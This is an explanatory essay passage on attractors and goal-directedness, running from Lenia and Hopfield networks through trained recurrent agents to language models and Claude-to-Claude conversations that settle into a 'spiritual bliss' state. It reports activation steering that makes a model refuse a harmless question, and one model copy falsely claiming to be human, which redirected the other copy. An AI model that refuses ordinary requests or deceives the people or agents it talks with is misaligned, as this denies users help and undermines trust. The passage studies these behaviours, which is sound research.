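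A mask on the right side made the pattern turn left, and a mask on the left made it turn right. The mask positions that caused the largest turns were next to those that killed the pattern or ruined its shape. No large turn occurred during a quick recovery with little distortion, but many long, distorted recoveries produced hardly any turn.

Cool and colleagues explain this by partial equifinality. The pattern returns to its shape from many disturbed states, but the direction it then travels depends on the disturbance. The rule treats all directions alike, so a pattern is equally stable whichever way it travels. Similarly, the bump of activity in the fly's heading ring is equally stable at any position on the ring.

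A simple model shows why a large turn might require a long or distorted recovery. Let y be the distortion and h the heading, and suppose that

y′ = −ky

h′ = cy

The distortion dies away at a rate set by k, and the heading turns only while there is some distortion left. Added up over the whole recovery, the turn is

c × y(0)/k

With an initial distortion of 1, a recovery rate k of 0.1 per step and a turning rate c of 3 degrees per step, the pattern turns by 30 degrees. If it recovers half as fast, it turns by 60 degrees. Recovery tends to be slow near the edge of a basin, as a marble released near the ridge between two hollows starts to roll slowly. This would explain why the places where damage causes large turns are next to those where it is lethal.

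The constant c has opposite signs on the two sides of the body, so the turns from a head-on encounter roughly cancel. Consistent with this, O2u redirected best when it met a mask at an angle. Where c is close to zero, even a long recovery leaves the heading unchanged. S1s mostly lacks the link between distortion and turning, and its lethal zone covers most of its front, so it has little chance to turn before it dies.

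Cool and colleagues point out that a pattern could just as well have turned toward the masks, and nothing selected these patterns for avoiding them. A sample of four, three of which avoided the masks, is too small to show how common avoidance is among Lenia's patterns.

A Lenia pattern doesn't control its heading either. Unlike the flies that turned back after experimenters shifted their heading signal, a pattern that has turned keeps going in the new direction, because nothing stores its earlier direction. The pattern also doesn't control its shape, in the sense of acting on a measurement of it, because each cell uses a local average and no cell measures the whole shape.

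### Grading the bowl by its basin

Heylighen defines a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium, which excludes the ball in the bowl. Cool and colleagues object that this also excludes Lenia, whose patterns keep their shape and get around obstacles but have no energy, and so cannot be far from equilibrium. They suggest that researchers might instead measure goal-directedness using the geometry of a system's attractor and basin. Relevant features could include how many ways the system can vary while remaining in its attractor, how disturbances move it among those variations, and what happens near the basin's edge. They leave open whether geometry alone is enough.

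Such a measure would include the ball on the same scale as living things. The ball would presumably score low, because the bowl has a single resting point and every recovery ends there. This would improve on persistence and plasticity, on which the ball in syrup scores perfectly.

However, a passive object could also score well. Suppose someone cut slanting grooves into the sides of the level circular gutter, where a marble can rest anywhere. A marble pushed up one side would then roll back down to a different place, and a harder push would move it farther along. The gutter would have both properties that Cool and colleagues require for avoidance: a direction in which the system is free to vary, and disturbances that move it in that direction.

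The thermostat would score poorly. The unheated shed and the room with an accurate thermometer obey the same equation, so any measure based only on attractors and basins must give them the same score, close to the ball's.

In the same study, Cool and colleagues use the term "cognitive basin" for the part of a basin that one kind of disturbance can reach, such as the states that masking produces in a Lenia pattern. This idea could distinguish the room from the shed and the ball. If the disturbance is a false reading, the room's cognitive basin covers a range of temperatures, whereas the shed and the ball stay at their resting points.

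## Recurrent networks that settle into stored states

The lizard's rule came from training, and nobody can identify the part of it that encodes the tail. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network whose stored patterns are easy to locate because a one-line formula stores them.

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, wanted a memory that could retrieve a whole item from part of it. For example, given only Wannier's name and the year, it should return the full reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, even if someone misspells the name as "Vannier." He noticed that some simple physical systems behave in much this way. A particle moving with friction in a landscape with two hollows comes to rest in one of them. If each hollow stands for a memory, the particle's starting point is a partial reminder and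 its resting point is the complete memory.

### Four units and one memory

A Hopfield network consists of units that each have the value 1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, which changes the arithmetic slightly.) Every pair of units has a connection whose weight is the same in both directions. A unit's input is the sum of the other units' values, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. The units update one at a time in random order. A unit becomes 1 if its input is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if it is zero.

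To store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), make each weight the product of the two stored values. The weight between the first two units is then 1, as is the weight between the last two, and the other four weights are −1. Now start the network from a damaged copy, (−1, 1, −1, −1), in which the first unit has the wrong value. Its input is

(1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3

so it flips back to 1. The inputs to the other three units are 1, −1 and −1, which match the values they already have, so they stay as they are even if they update first.

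Hopfield also defined an energy for the network:

E = −(the sum, over all pairs of units, of weight × value × value)

In the stored pattern, each of the six pairs contributes 1 to the sum, so E is −6. In the damaged copy, the three pairs that include the first unit contribute −1 each and the other three contribute 1 each, so E is 0. The repair lowers the energy from 0 to −6.

The energy never rises. Let s be a unit's value and h its input. The terms of E that involve this unit add up to −sh. If the unit flips, they add up to sh, so the energy changes by 2sh. A unit flips only when its value and input have opposite signs, so 2sh is negative. (In the example, 2sh is 2 × (−1) × 3, or −6.) Because every flip lowers the energy, the network never returns to a state it has left. It has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop.

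The proof depends on each connection having the same weight in both directions. Hopfield also simulated networks of 30 units without this restriction. They usually settled into a stable state, but some alternated between two states, and others wandered chaotically within a small region.

The mirror image of the stored pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1), is also an attractor. Every value has changed sign, so the product of any two values is the same as before. The energy is again −6, and no unit flips. A network that starts with three of the four values wrong is one flip from the mirror image and settles there. If two values are wrong, the result depends on which unit happens to update first. From (−1, −1, −1, −1), the network recovers the stored pattern if unit 1 updates first, and ends in the mirror image if unit 3 does.

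A network can store several patterns by using the sum of the weights that each pattern would require by itself. Hopfield stored five patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85 percent of the runs ended in a stored pattern or the mirror image of one, and 10 percent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. When he started from a damaged pattern with no more than five wrong values, the network reached the nearest pattern over 90 percent of the time. With 12 wrong values, it did so only 20 percent of the time. Recall becomes very unreliable beyond about 15 patterns for every 100 units.

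### Why recall is not pursuit

Recall from a damaged version of a pattern is equifinal, since many different starting states end in the same stored pattern. It also involves a kind of comparison. With one stored pattern, a unit's input is the number of other units that agree with the pattern minus the number that disagree, all multiplied by the unit's own stored value. Each unit therefore responds to how well the rest of the network matches the pattern stored in the weights.

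Settling corrects only the network's own activity. The network cannot sense or change anything outside itself. Its starting state is a cue, and only this cue and the order of the updates determine which memory it retrieves. If the cue is too badly damaged, the network settles into the wrong memory, where the energy can be as low as in the right one, and nothing triggers a further search.

Unlike a Hopfield network, a reader who wants Kramers and Wannier's paper corrects her mistakes. If she takes the wrong volume from the shelf, she notices and puts it back, and if the library is closed, she tries another library. She may depend on a Hopfield-like memory for the reference, but she pursues the paper by comparing the reference with the volumes she finds and looking until they match.

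### Finding where a trained network stops

Hopfield chose his patterns in advance. Training a recurrent network on a task doesn't reveal which attractors it has developed, and running the network only shows the ones it happens to reach. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a method that has become standard. If F(x) is the rate at which a network's state x changes, they calculate

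q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is zero exactly where the state stops changing. A computer then starts from many states that the network passes through during its task and changes each one little by little so as to lower q.

The search also finds points where a running network would never settle, which is useful because these points can mark the boundary between basins. The model of a flatworm's wound, x′ = x − x³, ends at −1 or 1 when it runs, but a search that starts near 0 and lowers q ends at 0, the boundary between the two basins. In a network with many units, such a boundary often contains a saddle point, which attracts the state from most directions and repels it along one or a few others, like a mountain pass between two valleys.

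Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three independent settings, each either 1 or −1, which brief pulses could change. They searched for points where the network's state would stay still and found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each possible combination of the settings, and most of the others were saddles. As they gradually increased the strength of a single pulse, the state moved closer to a saddle and, past some strength, crossed to the other memory. Nobody had designed the network to have eight attractors or saddles between them.

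Other tasks produced other shapes. A network that had to output the average of the last two pulses needed to hold two numbers that could each take any value, and it developed a nearly flat sheet of points at which its state barely moved. A network that had to produce waves developed loops, each with a point at its center that repelled the state. Theorists also study resting points arranged in lines or in rings, as in the fly's compass. *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025) defines a continuous attractor as a set of resting points that are all stable, meaning that a state that starts close to one of them stays close.

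Most points on the sheet were not true resting points. The state drifted along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but a typical trial lasted about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a state can last for a very long time without being an attractor. An experimenter who sees a network hold a state for the length of a trial therefore can't conclude that the network would return to that state after a push.

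*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same pattern of resting points. The pattern is therefore a better guide than the weights to what a network does, but it doesn't show what any of the points is for.

### An attractor that keeps moving

Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, applied the method to a much larger system, the Continuous Thought Machine. This recurrent network classifies a photograph by updating its state 50 times while it looks at different parts of the image. It also keeps a running memory of its own activity. When Hannagan froze this memory at a given step and repeated the update, the state almost always converged to a single point. In 3,456 restarts, from random states or from states belonging to other images, it reached the same point every time.

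This shows all the usual signs of equifinality, but in normal operation the network never reaches the point, because the point moves as the memory changes at every step. The network's state is on average about seven times closer to where the point was one step earlier than to where it is now. The attractors of Beer's circle-catching agent also shifted before its network could reach them.

Hannagan found the attracting points in an untrained copy of the network too, so the attraction comes from the architecture and is not evidence of what the network learned to do. Most of the movement is also common to all images. The image does affect where the point is, and from the first step a simple classifier could usually tell from the point's position alone which of 50 kinds of object the photograph showed. The point's position is therefore more like a fact about the photograph than a goal.

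### A loop that stores a route

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied recurrent networks that choose an agent's actions. In one task, the agent had to find its way through a 10-by-10 maze while seeing only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. Whenever it reached the end or ran out of time, it went back to the start of the same maze but kept its internal state. After a few attempts, the agent settled into a route, and its internal state settled into a closed loop that repeated once per attempt. The same happened with other games, training methods and kinds of network.

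The loops are attractors. When Li and colleagues disturbed the agent's internal state or its surroundings, the internal state soon returned to the loop. Small disturbances shrank in trained networks but grew in networks with random weights. This differs from Hannagan's result and suggests that the stability here came from training.

To test whether the loops matter for behavior, Li and colleagues put states from an agent's loop into the agent before it had explored the maze. They kept only the features of the loop that corresponded most closely to behavior and randomized the rest. The agent then skipped most of its exploration, and the time it typically needed to settle on the best route fell from about 250 steps to about 50. When they randomized only the behavior-related features, the advantage disappeared.

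This is strong evidence that the loop stores something the agent uses to get through the maze. It could be the location of the end or the sequence of turns that leads there. Either would let the agent take the right route at once, as long as the maze is unchanged.

### Basins in language models

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is not recurrent in Hopfield's sense, because it passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of different layers instead of applying one rule repeatedly. Researchers still describe its activations, the lists of numbers passed between layers, in terms of basins. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) conjectures that the layers draw prompts about the same subject, such as the programming language Python, into one region, however people phrase them.

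Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that a language model's layers kept neighboring points close together around activations that came from real text. Between two such activations, there was usually a barrier where the layers pushed neighboring points apart. They think these basins explain why a model goes on writing sensible text after someone alters its activations. They attribute this to "passive dynamics" and compare it to a dead trout, which can swim upstream in turbulent water because of how its body bends.

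They then moved activations between basins. When they asked Llama 3 why the sky is blue and pushed the activation of the first token of its answer into a basin associated with refusals, the model refused to answer. They hadn't changed the activations of the later tokens, but these fell into the refusal basin too. In another experiment, they made a model that was reading English continue in Chinese. When they aimed for the lowest point of the Chinese basin each time, the next token was Chinese 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a push of fixed strength, on web text they had not used to tune the fixed push.

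The refusal basin and the Chinese basin both have a large effect on what the model writes, but it doesn't follow that the model is trying to refuse or to write Chinese. If being a strong attractor were enough to make something a goal, making false statements would count as one of the model's goals. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes correct and false continuations of a text as two basins of unequal stability. Disturbing a single step turned a correct continuation into a false one in 87.5 percent of cases, and the false ones were hard to turn back.

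### A choice held in a mouse's brain

Brains also hold choices in attractors. In 2019 Hidehiko Inagaki, Karel Svoboda and their colleagues published an experiment in which a sound signaled whether a mouse should lick left or right. The mouse had to remember the instruction during a short delay before licking. Throughout the delay, neurons stayed active in a region at the front of the brain that helps plan movements.

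A single neuron typically responds to an input for only about 20 milliseconds, according to the Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019), so something must keep the activity going for much longer. Individual cells might do this by responding more slowly than usual, but the experimenters found no sign of that when they injected current into cells. The other explanation is that the neurons keep one another active. Such a network might have a continuous range of stable states, like a ball on flat ground, or just two, like a ball that can rest in either of two valleys. With a continuous range, random influences would make the activity differ more and more from trial to trial during the wait, but the activity became more similar across trials.

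The experimenters also disturbed the activity with light, which drives neurons that carry a suitable gene. Usually the activity went back to the state it had been moving toward, and the mouse licked on the correct side. Occasionally, after the same sound, it went to the other state, and then the mouse tended to lick on the wrong side.

Unlike the Hopfield network's patterns, the two states thus store a choice that guides the mouse's later action. They may still represent only a tongue movement. If the experimenters had switched the water spouts during the wait, in a way the mouse could perceive, a mouse that had stored a movement would have licked toward the old side, while one that had stored the aim of getting water would have licked toward the new side.

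### What would make an attractor a goal

An attractor in a network may therefore store a fact, a choice or a goal, and it is stable in the same way in each case. Two further conditions distinguish a goal. The system's behavior must depend on the gap between the attractor and the situation as the system perceives it. If someone replaces the attractor with another, the system must also move toward the new end by routes that suit its current circumstances.

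Showing that a system depends on an attractor does not show that the attractor acts as its goal. *Ghost Attractor Networks* (2026) describes a controller with a separate basin for each of several tasks. Swapping one task's attractor for another's increased the error in the controller's actions 74-fold. The controller evidently uses its attractors, but a large error would be expected whether the swap made it pursue the other task or simply stopped it from working.

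Psychologists test whether a behavior comes from a goal or a habit, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) applies their test to goals in general. An experimenter moves the water in a maze after a rat has learned where it is. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little new training, that is evidence that it was going there for the water, because a goal combines with new knowledge to produce new behavior. A habit would continue until training wore it away.

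An experiment on an artificial agent comes close to meeting both conditions. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies an agent that learns to reach a given place and represents each place as a list of numbers. The agent headed for the nearest places whose representation resembled the goal's, even when there was a shorter, direct path to the goal. When the experimenters made an ordinary patch of the maze match the goal's representation, the agent often detoured through it. When they made a region look unlike the goal, the agent found other ways around it. Its behavior depends on comparing where it is with where it should be, and an experimenter can mislead it by falsifying one side of that comparison. The experimenters did not replace the goal itself, however.

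*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes changing the target inside a network, though the result is hard to interpret. The network controls an agent trained to find cheese, and parts of it track where the cheese is. Raising a single activation in those parts could draw the agent to a chosen spot. This worked reliably for spots in the upper right of the maze, where the cheese had been during training, and less well elsewhere.

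Those places may hold the network's estimate of where the cheese is, in which case the edit gave the agent a false reading and left its goal unchanged. A false reading is easy to confuse with a changed goal. In the thermostat's rule, k(r − s), raising the dial r by 3 degrees has exactly the same effect as making the thermometer s read 3 degrees too low. Telling them apart requires an agent that uses the same reading for two purposes. Suppose an agent fetches the cheese on one signal and avoids it on another. A false reading of the cheese's location would mislead the agent in both cases, while a change to the goal of fetching it would affect only the first.

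### Swapping the attractor

A direct test would use a recurrent agent that has to remember its destination. Each trial starts with a color that indicates which of several rooms the agent should go to, and then the color disappears. After training, the experimenters look for the attractors that hold the destination while the agent walks. While the agent is walking to room A, they replace A's attractor with the one for room B. They must leave the rest of its internal state alone, because that state also holds the agent's record of where it is.

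Suppose B is 3 squares east and 2 north of the start, and the agent has already gone 5 squares east. If the attractor stores a destination, the agent should now go 2 squares west and 2 north. If it stores a list of moves, the agent should go 3 squares east and 2 north, ending up 5 squares east of B. If it stores only the color, perhaps because the agent has to report it later, the agent should walk on to A and give the wrong report.

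Two changes would make the result more convincing. The experimenters could put a wall across the new route, where the agent has never met one, to see whether it finds another way to B. They could also mislead the agent about its position by showing it everything as it would look from one square farther east. If the agent acts on the gap between B and its perceived position, it should then stop one square west of B. As a control, they should swap in the attractor from another trial with the same destination, which should change nothing.

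The fly passed several of these tests, but it represents its heading and its goal in separate groups of neurons, and artificial agents may not. A network does not always use the information that someone can read from it, so finding a destination in its state is only a first step. Swapping the attractor would show which differences between stored states change where the agent goes, although it would not fully answer Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that a goal is hard to tell from a more narrowly described version of it.

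The route to a goal may be stored separately from the goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Its internal state contains something like a plan, which records for each square whether the agent will step there and, if so, from which direction. When both a short and a long route were available, editing the plan to rule out the short route and point toward the long one could make the agent take the long one. Such an edit changes the route but not the destination, so a change of route after a swap is not by itself evidence of a new goal. The agent also has to arrive somewhere that only the new goal would explain.

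A goal may also have no separate part that an experimenter can replace. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the work on the cheese-finding agent to mazes with several targets. The network selected among them by strongly suppressing activity in certain regions of its map of the maze, without developing a specialized channel for each target. The pattern of suppression changed as the agent collected things. If a swap fails to redirect such an agent, the experimenters may have replaced the wrong thing.

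## Conversations between language models that drift to the same place

Attractors in a trained network are patterns in the network's activity, whereas in a conversation between two language models, the text they write settles into a pattern. Each model rereads the conversation before it replies, and its reply becomes part of what the other model reads next.

The best-known case appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests that its developer, Anthropic, published in May 2025. Experimenters connected two copies of the model and gave them little more than an open invitation, such as "You have complete freedom." In 90 to 100 percent of these conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic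 unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank space that stood for silence.

Anthropic also counted words and emojis in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of about 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis, roughly nine-tenths of the total across all 200.

Anthropic named this ending the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training. Opus 4 also reached the state in automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. This happened within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions. One of these interactions began with plans for a network of darknet sites and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

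### Other models, other endings

Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 covered 1,160 conversations with each of three models, including Opus 4. Spiritual declarations were rare in all three. Most of the simulated scenarios were extreme, such as attempts to get help with nuclear weapons, so the 13 percent figure may depend on which tests Anthropic ran and how it counted.

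In April 2026 Anthropic repeated the open-ended test on several generations of Claude for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.1 reached spiritual bliss, here meaning long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis, in 32 percent of its conversations. Models from the 4.5 generation on never did. Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emojis 57 percent of the time. In 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies stayed coherent but kept returning to why they could not finish.

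Meditations on Digital Minds' *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports a conjecture that the newer model's greater awareness of being tested disrupted the mood of these conversations. Anthropic's later cards don't help to settle this, since the tables of contents in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, list no section on such conversations.

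Outside researchers got a different result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2026 Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Sonnet 4.5 settled into spiritual bliss, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The results for Sonnet 4.5 may differ because Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted any meditative ending, not only the emoji-filled kind.

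They conclude that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue and not a particular model's characteristics, because models reach it from different starting points. But all the conversations opened with "Hello!" after an open-ended prompt. And three of the seven models mostly ended elsewhere, so the model matters as well.

Conversations between other models end differently. The experiments in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* ran 30-turn conversations from five openings. Two copies of GPT-5.2 typically designed procedures and kept writing improved versions of them, while two copies of Grok drifted into word salad.

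In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of a model debate one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing for and one against. They turned each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the result reflected the model more than the topic. Debates by different models began in a shared region, then each model's debates moved toward a separate region. This also happened when both copies had neutral roles, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

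Ko and Geiping measure how separate these regions are by dividing the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points. They take any value above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score is above 1 for any two sets because the distances between them already include the spread within each. Two identical sets of points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs are better evidence than this score that each model has a characteristic ending.

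### How a small bias could compound

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the ending to a slight bias that the conversation amplifies. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the character that best fits this description is "kind of a hippie." A person who talks to Claude about spreadsheets will hardly notice the bias, but when two copies of Claude talk to each other, both have it and neither changes the subject.

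The arithmetic is simple. Let x be the share of a message that concerns some theme. Suppose each reply keeps 95 percent of the share in the message it answers, and adds 2 percentage points of its own:

new x = 0.95x + 0.02

Two copies that start from zero reach 31 percent after 30 messages and level off at 40 percent, where each reply loses 2 points and adds 2. That level is 20 times the model's lean of 2 percent. If a person always writes about something else, x is zero in their messages and the model's replies stay at 2 percent.

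The same arithmetic can explain why partners influenced each other unequally when Ko and Geiping paired different models. Claude Haiku resisted change and drew others into its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to move. Suppose that model A keeps half of the theme it reads and adds 20 points, so two copies of A settle at 40 percent. Model B keeps 90 percent and adds nothing, so two copies of B settle at zero. When A talks to B, A settles at about 36 percent and B at about 33. B moves much further than A only because it echoes more, so A doesn't need to try to persuade it.

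Real conversations also change in kind. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes Claude Sonnet 4 and another company's model, Kimi K2, moving from discussing consciousness to increasingly ornate talk of "cosmic comedy." A conversation can also get stuck repeating a text that prompts its own repetition. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues found that when language models communicate only with themselves or each other, texts tend to evolve that make any model reply with something similar. Farewells plausibly work this way, because the usual answer to a goodbye is another goodbye.

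### Loops without a conversation

Simpler loops show whether repetition alone is enough for convergence. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a range of models paraphrased human-written texts, then paraphrased the result, for 15 rounds. There are many ways to reword a paragraph, but the texts soon fell into short cycles, which had two steps according to Ko and Geiping. The cycles persisted across models, prompts and text lengths, and alternating between prompts or models disturbed them only slightly.

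Language models are unlikely to want to alternate between two wordings, so a loop of models paraphrasing a text can settle into that pattern without preferring any subject. However, a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning of the original, so a text about whales and a text about taxes should end in different cycles. Paraphrasing therefore better explains why conversations get stuck than why so many of Claude's got stuck on the same theme.

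*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) studies another kind of loop, in which one step generates an image from a text and the next describes the image. The loop starts either from a text or from a photograph chosen to show some emotion. Each image's similarity to the one before, scored with a maximum of 1, was generally above 0.75 from the second round on, except when the loop started from a text about happiness.

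A loop can drift slowly even when each round is very similar to the last. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a loop of pictures and descriptions that started from the words "a happy day" and moved gradually from a wedding photo shoot to a walk in a garden, with every picture still fitting the original words. A picture always contains details that the text left open, and the next description adds some of them. Loops that started from an image stayed close to it. So repetition does not guarantee a single end state, and the outcome depends on what each step adds and discards.

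### Pushing a conversation off course

The tests for goal-directed systems apply to conversations too, but researchers have tried some of them only informally.

Conversations with many different openings do reach the same end state, but those openings have been much alike. Anthropic's 200 conversations began with different phrasings of the same invitation. The tests with assigned tasks started further from that invitation, and most of them did not reach bliss. Two copies of GPT-5.2 that started with climbing didn't reach their usual procedures either, and ended up repeating the same lines about how climbing grades vary from gym to gym.

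Nobody in these studies interrupted a settled conversation with something unrelated and then let the copies continue to see whether they returned to where they had settled. Lopez-Sola and colleagues put harmful requests to models after a finished dialogue, but the two copies never resumed their conversation. The models generally answered more safely than they did without the dialogue, and for DeepSeek, a dialogue about arithmetic also made harmful requests succeed less often. In a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok, Sonnet itself interrupted, writing that the exchange showed signs of "pattern-lock" and suggesting they end it. The two then converged on repeating a few symbols.

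The experimenters tried to block the usual topic by giving GPT-5.2 a prompt that forbade frameworks, protocols, numbered versions and similar things, and asked for natural conversation. The conversation began with remarks on why busy days can feel alike, had moved to a branching system for choosing a ten-minute task by turn 22, and ended with a set of rules for writing a paragraph. The old habit may simply have come back as the prompt lost its influence, although the result looks like plasticity. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite evidence that models drift away from their initial instructions within a few rounds of dialogue. When the experimenters combined the same prompt with the request to talk about climbing, the conversation stayed on climbing in all three runs.

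The only evidence about how false information affects these conversations comes from an accident. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* points out a run in which a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 falsely announced that the conversation was over and that it had been a human all along. As the commenter reads the next reply, the other copy accepted that it had been talking to a person and reconsidered the whole exchange in that light. This shows that a false statement can redirect a conversation, but not that either copy was steering toward anything.

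### A preference or a drift

There is a good case that the endings reveal something about the models. Under similar instructions, different models end in different places, and further training changes where a model ends. In the same experiments, checkpoints of the open model OLMo repeated themselves word for word at one stage of training and showed much more variety at a later one. A commenter suggests that the endings may reflect preferences, since only the model decides where the conversation goes when there is no user or task. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 transcripts of its conversations, the model said that the conversations involved things it valued and should continue.

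Another commenter answers that local habits can produce the same result, as when someone who is full keeps eating potato chips until the bowl is empty, even though they are making her feel worse. Those who see an inner state behind the bliss disagree about what it would be. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* considers retreat and breakdown as possible explanations, as well as fulfillment.

Convergence cannot settle the matter. The rule for the echoing model, 0.95x + 0.02, can also be written as

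new x = x + 0.05(0.4 − x)

which describes a model that aims for 40 percent and closes a twentieth of the gap with each reply. The two rules produce the same conversations from every start, just as the shed and the room with an accurate thermometer have the same temperature records.

The false-input test is harder to apply here because the transcript is both the state of the conversation and the models' only information about that state, so editing it changes both. An experimenter could instead leave the transcript alone and add a false summary, for instance one in which the copies have already discussed consciousness for hours when they have barely mentioned it. A model that aims for a certain amount of discussion of consciousness should turn to something else, while a model that echoes what it reads should bring up consciousness more.

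Without that test, the evidence suggests different explanations for the topic and the ending. Opus 4 tended to bring up consciousness in its first message, before a loop had amplified anything, so this looks like a real disposition. The bliss came later and depended on the conversation being unable to stop. When Anthropic let the copies end their conversations, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically without the spiritual language, emojis or silence. This is some evidence that the model wasn't seeking bliss, though leaving may be a trained habit, since polite conversations usually end after the thanks.
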